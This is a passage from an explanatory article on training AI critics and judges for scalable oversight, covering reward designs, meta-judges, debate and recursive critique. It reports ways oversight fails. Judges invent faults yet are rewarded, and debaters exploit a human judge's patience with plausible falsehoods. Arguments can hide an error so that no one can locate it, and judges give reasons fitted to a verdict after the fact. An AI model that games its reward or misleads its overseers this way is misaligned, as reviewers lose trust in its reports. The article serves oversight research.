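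A trainer can avoid mistaking a reviewer's silence about a step for approval by asking her which steps she checked. If she checked step 2 and didn't criticize it, the trainer can treat the AI judge's claim that step 2 is wrong as false. But if she didn't check step 9, her silence is not evidence for or against a claim about that step.

More reviewers help only if they know different things. If three reviewers check nine different steps between them and find no errors, the chance that the argument is sound rises to 91%, but it stays at 59% if they all check the same three steps. Errors may also be more common in the hard steps. If only one error in ten falls in a step that a reviewer can check, a review that finds no errors raises the chance that the argument is sound only from 50% to 53%.

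The judge also has to learn from the 150 remarks how to find the other 350 errors. It may catch the division by zero in step 9 if it learns to look for that error everywhere, but it won't if it learns only which complaints reviewers make about easy steps.

There is some evidence that this kind of learning carries over to new material. Nie and colleagues' trained checker also gained 4.3 points on the research-level problems, which weren't in its training data, compared with 19.2 points on competition problems. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic on code, and it also found faults in other kinds of answers.

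### Errors that are hard to locate

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a claim rests on many smaller claims, one of them is false, and neither side of a debate knows which. If there are 1,000 of these smaller claims, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one. The reviewer may rightly distrust the argument but can't write a useful critique of it.

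*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules that let an honest debater win using about as much computation as a dishonest one. The result is theoretical and depends on assumptions about the argument's stability.

Real errors can also be spread across a piece of work. McAleese and colleagues didn't test bugs that involve many distant lines of a program. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs, 25 of which had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. Another 74 had reasoning errors, which include logical gaps and simple miscalculations, so a short remark could describe some of them.

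### Critics that help people find faults

AI systems can help people find faults to write about. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), researchers at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

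The researchers asked readers to list flaws in summaries of long passages, with or without eight critiques from a model. For some passages, another person had written a deliberately misleading summary and recorded its hidden flaw. Readers found that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. For summaries written by the model, readers found at least one flaw in 78% of them with the critiques and 54% without.

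The critiques didn't make readers noticeably less accurate. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged that 71% of readers' points were valid when readers had critiques, compared with 73% when they didn't. But readers with critiques made more points, so the number of invalid points also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

McAleese and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to review code. They needed programs with known faults, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

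Planting faults in difficult work also makes it easier to critique, because the person who plants a fault doesn't have to find it. But planted faults differ from the mistakes models make naturally, so a critic trained on them may get better at finding the wrong kind of mistake.

Contractors preferred the models' critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones in 63% of cases. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, but it also made more petty complaints and reported more bugs that didn't exist.

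Finding more faults and inventing more tend to go together, because a longer list of claims is likely to contain more of both. The researchers controlled this by sampling many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + weight × number of passages criticized.

A larger weight produces longer critiques that miss fewer problems but contain more false claims. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions contained fewer invented bugs than the unedited ones and caught a similar number of real bugs.

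CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors who rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% figure covers only answers where it reported a problem, but it did find problems that a person had missed.

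### Rewarding only real faults

An AI judge of proofs can earn the full reward while inventing faults. If experts give a flawed proof half marks and the judge does too, its score is correct even if the error it describes doesn't exist.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, added a second check to prevent this. Their judge lists a proof's faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts graded a sample of these critiques, and the researchers used the grades to train a meta-judge. It checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. For a critique in the right format,

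reward = (1 − distance from the experts' score) × meta-judge's grade.

The table shows possible rewards for a proof that experts scored 0.5.

| Judge's output | Score part | Meta-judge's grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, with the real omission | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, with an invented fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, with the real omission treated as fatal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

This resembles the product rule, except that the meta-judge checks whether the fault is real rather than whether a person named the same one. The judge can therefore be rewarded for finding a fault that the experts missed, as long as its score is close to theirs.

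The average grade for the judge's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The meta-judge that gave these grades also supplied part of the training reward, so some of the improvement may come from the judge learning to write critiques that this meta-judge grades highly.

The researchers later used the same check to label new proofs. The judge critiques each proof several times, and the meta-judge votes on whether the reported faults are real. A proof gets a low score if enough critiques with confirmed faults give it that score, and full marks if no fault is confirmed. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human labeling, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

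Given a lot of computation, a proof-writing model trained using the judge solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the judge's own grades, but this also means that people could still grade the work.

### Critiques of critiques

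If checking a critique is easier than writing one, checking a critique of a critique may be easier still. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this with 32 annotators on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. One group answered the questions. A second group read two of those answers, then gave their own with reasons. A third group did the same after also reading two of the second group's critiques.

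Each level takes more work than the one below it, so the researchers compared it with majority votes at lower levels that took about the same effort. The last column gives the better of those votes.

| Questions | Answers | Critiques | Critiques of critiques | Best vote for equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
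| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but critiques of critiques beat the best vote by more than about one question only in mathematics. Most of the improvement may therefore come from combining several people's work.

The researchers then had people review the work of AI models on questions that were harder for those people than for the models.

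| Test and size of the AI model | Person alone | AI alone | Person reviews AI answers | Person reviews AI critiques | One level higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7 billion | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72 billion | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

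In all four rows, people who read the AI's answers did better than either the AI or a person alone. This is encouraging for oversight, because the reviewers were worse at the questions than the models they reviewed. The highest level lowered accuracy in three of the four rows, so adding levels doesn't reliably help.

Models were worse at reviewing their own work. When one model with 14 billion parameters read two wrong answers, it gave the right answer in only 1.1% of its critiques. If the first level misses the correct answer, later levels seldom recover it.

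*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly found that critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. In at least 89% of the judges' wrong approvals on a set of visual puzzles, the judge accepted the rule the other model proposed and followed that model's worked examples, but didn't test the rule on the part of the puzzle that mattered.

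### The nearest test of remark rewards

The experiments that rewarded judges for matching human remarks used chatbot answers and short translations that annotators had already rated or compared, so none of them tested work that people couldn't grade.

Most of the methods, including gating, depend on knowing the correct verdict, which may be unknown for very hard work. A confirmed fatal error shows that the argument containing it fails, but if no one reports an error, the correct verdict is still unknown. Hong and colleagues' self-distillation doesn't need a label, so it may be easier to try on such work, but they haven't tried this.

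Kong and colleagues come closest with proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end, distinguished fatal errors from easily repaired ones, and explained what was wrong. The researchers then used GRPO to train two versions of a judge. One was rewarded only for the right verdict, while the other's reward also depended on a meta-judge's comparison of its critique with the expert's notes.

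| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Verdict and critique reward | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| Full system | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The critique reward improved both, but the test had only 94 proofs, so the 4.8-point gain in rejecting invalid ones amounts to fewer than five proofs. Most of the full system's advantage came from extra training data, especially repaired proofs, and from accepting a proof only if it passed eight separate checks.

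The experts' notes were also useful for testing. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the experts, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had bad or incomplete reasons. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like notation or a conventional omission. A judge of difficult work has to learn which faults matter, and a critique can teach this only if it indicates how serious each fault is.

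### False but persuasive critiques

A wrong critique can still convince people. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that some misleading arguments seem plausible and take a long time to disprove. A dishonest debater can keep making them until the person deciding runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

Even an honest critique can narrow what people think about. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people used the same AI critique to rate a scientific paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial on one paper proves very little, but it's plausible that people who read the same critique will overlook the same things.

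One approach is to ask AI judges questions with definite answers. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges read explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. They approved 84% to 89% of the explanations when asked whether the reasons were correct, and their ratings barely beat chance at identifying the faithful ones. But when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, one judge distinguished good explanations from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.97. The researchers could tell this judge was good only because they could check its answers exactly.

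Reviewers can ask that each remark make a claim someone can test. "The proof lacks rigor" could start a long argument, but a reader can directly check "step 5 divides by x, which can be 0." This doesn't help with a false claim that only an expert can disprove. Such a claim can also mislead a meta-judge, particularly one with no trusted remark to compare the critique with.

### Faults that people overlook

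A judge trained on human critiques may learn to miss whatever people miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

The way researchers compare critiques can make this worse. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a language model to match a judge's reported errors with those found by expert referees. The model is instructed to treat the referees' list as "correct and complete". This is reasonable for a benchmark, but an F1 reward based on it would penalize a judge for reporting real errors that the referees missed.

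Models can already find such errors. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 preprints from OpenAI and in each one found mistakes that the company's internal models had overlooked. Shao and colleagues reward a judge for finding faults that prove to be real, which lets it find faults that annotators missed. Planting faults in the work also helps, because the trainer knows about them even when reviewers don't.

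Checking the same work many times is less reliable than it seems, because a judge that doesn't recognize a kind of error will miss it on every check. Shao and colleagues stopped revising a proof once it had passed 64 checks. If each check had an independent 20% chance of catching an error, the chance that all 64 would miss it would be less than one in a million, but that calculation doesn't apply to errors the judge doesn't recognize.

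### Reasons written to fit the verdict

A critique may sound sensible without being the reason for the judge's verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to judge pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words. They labeled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program. After each verdict, they corrected the labels and asked again. The judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries had not changed.

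The researchers then made the judges write down evidence from the texts before choosing, with no later edits allowed. This cut the changes in verdict to between 5% and 22%. Part of the improvement came from ties, which judges declared in more than 80% of cases under the new procedure and almost never before. The judges' explanations changed considerably even when their verdicts didn't.

A second model can check whether a critique supports the verdict, as the auditor in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* does. But a critique can fully support a verdict without having influenced it. A critique may also omit relevant information the model has. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognize some bad summaries but not explain what was wrong with them.

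Whether a critique reflects the judge's actual reasons matters more when the judge approves work than when it rejects it, because an approval names no fault that a person can check. If a critique correctly says that step 5 divides by zero, the argument fails, whatever led the judge to say so. The judge's reasons also matter when developers want to predict how it will behave on new work, since a judge that relies on labels or layout will fail when those change.

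### When a program can do the checking

Human critiques are unnecessary where a program can find the errors, as it often can in mathematics and code. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that complex tasks for AI agents may have no such automatic check, because several outcomes can be valid.

For proofs, a formal checker such as Lean can confirm every step if someone writes the proof in its language. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to help train a judge of proofs written in ordinary language. For a proof with an error, the judge's reward is

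0.7 × (share of right steps marked right) × (share of wrong steps marked wrong) + 0.3 if the verdict is correct.

The table applies this to a ten-step argument in which only step 5 is wrong.

| Steps the judge marks as wrong | Step part, before weighting | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 9 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.30 |
| All ten | 0 | 0.30 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The judge therefore earns little for the right verdict if it blames the wrong step, and no person has to write a remark.

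Someone still has to confirm that a formal proof proves the statement they meant. Tests have a similar limit. The faulty function for opening files would pass a test that tried one file in /safedir and another in /private. Once a reviewer has pointed out the problem with /safedir2, a developer can add that case to the tests, and a program can check for it from then on.
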